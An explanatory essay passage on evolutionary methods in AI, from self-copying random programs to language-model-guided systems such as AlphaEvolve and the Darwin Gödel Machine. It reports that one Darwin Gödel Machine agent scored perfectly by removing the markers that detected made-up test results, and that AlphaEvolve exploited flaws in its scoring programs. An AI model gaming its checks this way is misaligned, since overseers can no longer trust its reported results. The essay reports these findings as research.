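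Evolutionary search is also easy to spread across many computers, since each can test a different variant and send back only a score. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk, using an evolutionary method on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari games, their method needed three to ten times as much data as a standard form of reinforcement learning.

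In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues reported that they could use evolution to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, with only 30 variants in each round. Gradient descent had already pretrained these models. The arithmetic above assumes that every weight needs its own correction, but a pretrained model may need to change in only a few broad directions to get better at a particular task, and most random changes then do little harm.

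### Replicators from random programs

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program himself, so Tierra did not test whether such programs can arise unaided. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. At each step, the software joins two strings, runs the result as a program and separates them again. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, but these can copy bytes, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. Nobody scores the programs, but one that copies itself over its partners becomes more common.

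In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of runs. They took over about as often without random mutation. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, such programs had taken over in only 3 runs out of 1,000, so few of the successful runs could have started with a working replicator. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because the programs modified themselves and each other.

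However, the researchers could detect a replicator only after it had spread, and many replicators die out before then. When they planted one they had written by hand, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time. Two of them later helped build a test that recognises a single replicator. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used it in *BFF* to compare the soup with much simpler searches.

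| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs that interact in a soup | 5 million |
| New random strings, every byte equally likely | 29 million |
| New random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful extra byte | 94,000 |

Well-chosen random strings produced a replicator much sooner than the soup did, but this advantage depends on people knowing which bytes to favour. When Knierim and colleagues mutated one byte in 200 at each step instead of drawing new strings, the best mixture of bytes took 1.9 million programs to produce a replicator, while mutation that treated every byte alike took 950 million. John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs by random search in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

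The new results overturn the earlier explanation of how replicators first appear, but not of how they take over. A replicator can spread only by writing over other programs, so it still needs interaction to take over. Knierim and colleagues also prevented the soup from building long strings out of pieces it had copied earlier. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

People also choose the programming language, which strongly affects whether replicators appear. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of steps. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string of that length would match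 about once in 10^60 tries, though many other strings may also work.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the software that runs these programs stays fixed, so evolution can't change the rules of interaction. Some further evolution did happen within those rules. In a version based on the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, early replicators copied clumsily and were later replaced by ones that used the chip's special copying instructions. The replicators had become better at copying, much like the programs in Tierra.

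### Evolution guided by language models

Since 2022 researchers have combined the two methods by letting a language model propose the mutations. A random edit usually breaks a program, but a model trained on a great deal of code can suggest edits that make sense. The best-known systems are Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (May 2025), the Darwin Gödel Machine by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (May 2025), and Digital Red Queen (January 2026).

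| System | What varies | What scores it | Who set the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve a given problem | A test program | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a programming agent | Sets of programming tasks | The researchers |
| Digital Red Queen | Small programs that fight each other | Survival in battle | The researchers |

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of its best programs and gives some of them to Google's Gemini models, which suggest changes. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Google says that a scheduling program AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and that another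 program it found cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

Later that year Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. It was also very good at exploiting mistakes in the programs that scored it, much as Ray's parasites exploited their hosts, so the mathematicians had to write the scoring programs carefully.

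The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a machine that makes others like itself. It starts with one agent that can edit code, including its own. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, has it write a modified version of itself, and tests the new agent on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on one set of tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from making up results for tests they hadn't run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

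Only the code around the language model evolved, because the researchers kept the model's weights fixed. Ordinary training soon achieved more, with Anthropic reporting in November 2025 that its new model Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81 per cent of the full set of tasks from which the researchers had drawn their first group. Wenyi Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become, so always selecting the top-scoring agent may miss the one with the best descendants.

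*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and modified the warriors. Survivors share the points at each moment, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by crashing rivals. In a two-player battle worth 2 points, a warrior whose rival crashes halfway through gets 1.5 and the rival gets 0.5.

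A warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 per cent of human-designed warriors on average. The researchers evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human warriors, for 1,000 steps each. Together, the specialists beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but a typical specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent, because it had adapted to one opponent.

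Kumar and colleagues next ran the contest in rounds, with each new warrior evolving against all the earlier winners. The warriors became more versatile, and one beat about 80 per cent of the human designs. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed different, and each run changed more slowly as it went on. Part of the slowdown comes from the setup, since by the tenth round the newest opponent is only one of ten. Still, the experiment gave little sign that evolution would keep producing novelty indefinitely.

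### Whether advanced AI needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to some observer. The observer studies the first t products and tries to predict a later one, number T, with an average error that we can call L(t, T). The products are novel if, whatever t is, some later product is always harder to predict than the ones before it:

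for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

They are learnable if studying more of the earlier products always helps:

for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

A television that shows random static fails because, once the observer has learned that it is static, nothing more surprises them. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because the old channels don't help anyone predict the next one. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, passes when the observer is human, because it kept finding moves that surprised experts, who could study its games and improve. However, it could do this only in Go.

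By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended, because an observer who had learned the whole collection would find nothing new in the model's output. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. People make progress by inventing ideas, testing them and building on the results, and a machine that outdid people at everything would have to do the same. They don't think a model could learn to do this from a fixed collection of text, because people seldom write down how they made a discovery, including the false starts. It would need to run its own experiments and learn from them.

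The conclusion follows partly from their definition of superhuman intelligence, which includes making discoveries. A machine could beat every person at law, medicine and programming as people practise them today without being open-ended. They also predicted that progress from training on more human text alone would soon level off. This prediction is hard to check because developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve tests its ideas, but it works on whatever problem someone gives it and can't produce more surprises once it has found the best answer.

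### Marshall's selection and Gray's boats

Marshall's prediction counts as true only if machine intelligence grows out of copies that vary and compete, with nobody choosing among them. In the random soups, people choose the language and rules but not which programs survive, and those programs are good at little except copying. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce useful abilities, but people decide what counts as useful. Their mutations aren't accidents either, because a model that learned from human code generates them. So Marshall's prediction about selection has not come true so far.

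An older comparison, made by the American botanist Asa Gray in *The Atlantic* in 1860, fits these systems better. Gray wrote that a man alters his boat as circumstances require "and his wit suggest", and that people keep the best sorts for each use. He added that if boats could breed, they would pass on the changes as cattle do. He called the process natural selection, although people were choosing the boats. *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls this perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. In AlphaEvolve, a language model supplies most of the ingenuity, and the programs pass on their changes because software is easy to copy.

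Digital Red Queen is a harder case, because the opponents change as the warriors do and no person picks the winners. But the researchers wrote the points system, and the warriors can't leave the game or find their own computing power. Marshall's machines would have kept themselves running by finding their own fuel. A closer modern equivalent would be a population of AI agents that paid for their own computing, made altered copies of themselves and grew more intelligent over many generations without anyone scoring them.
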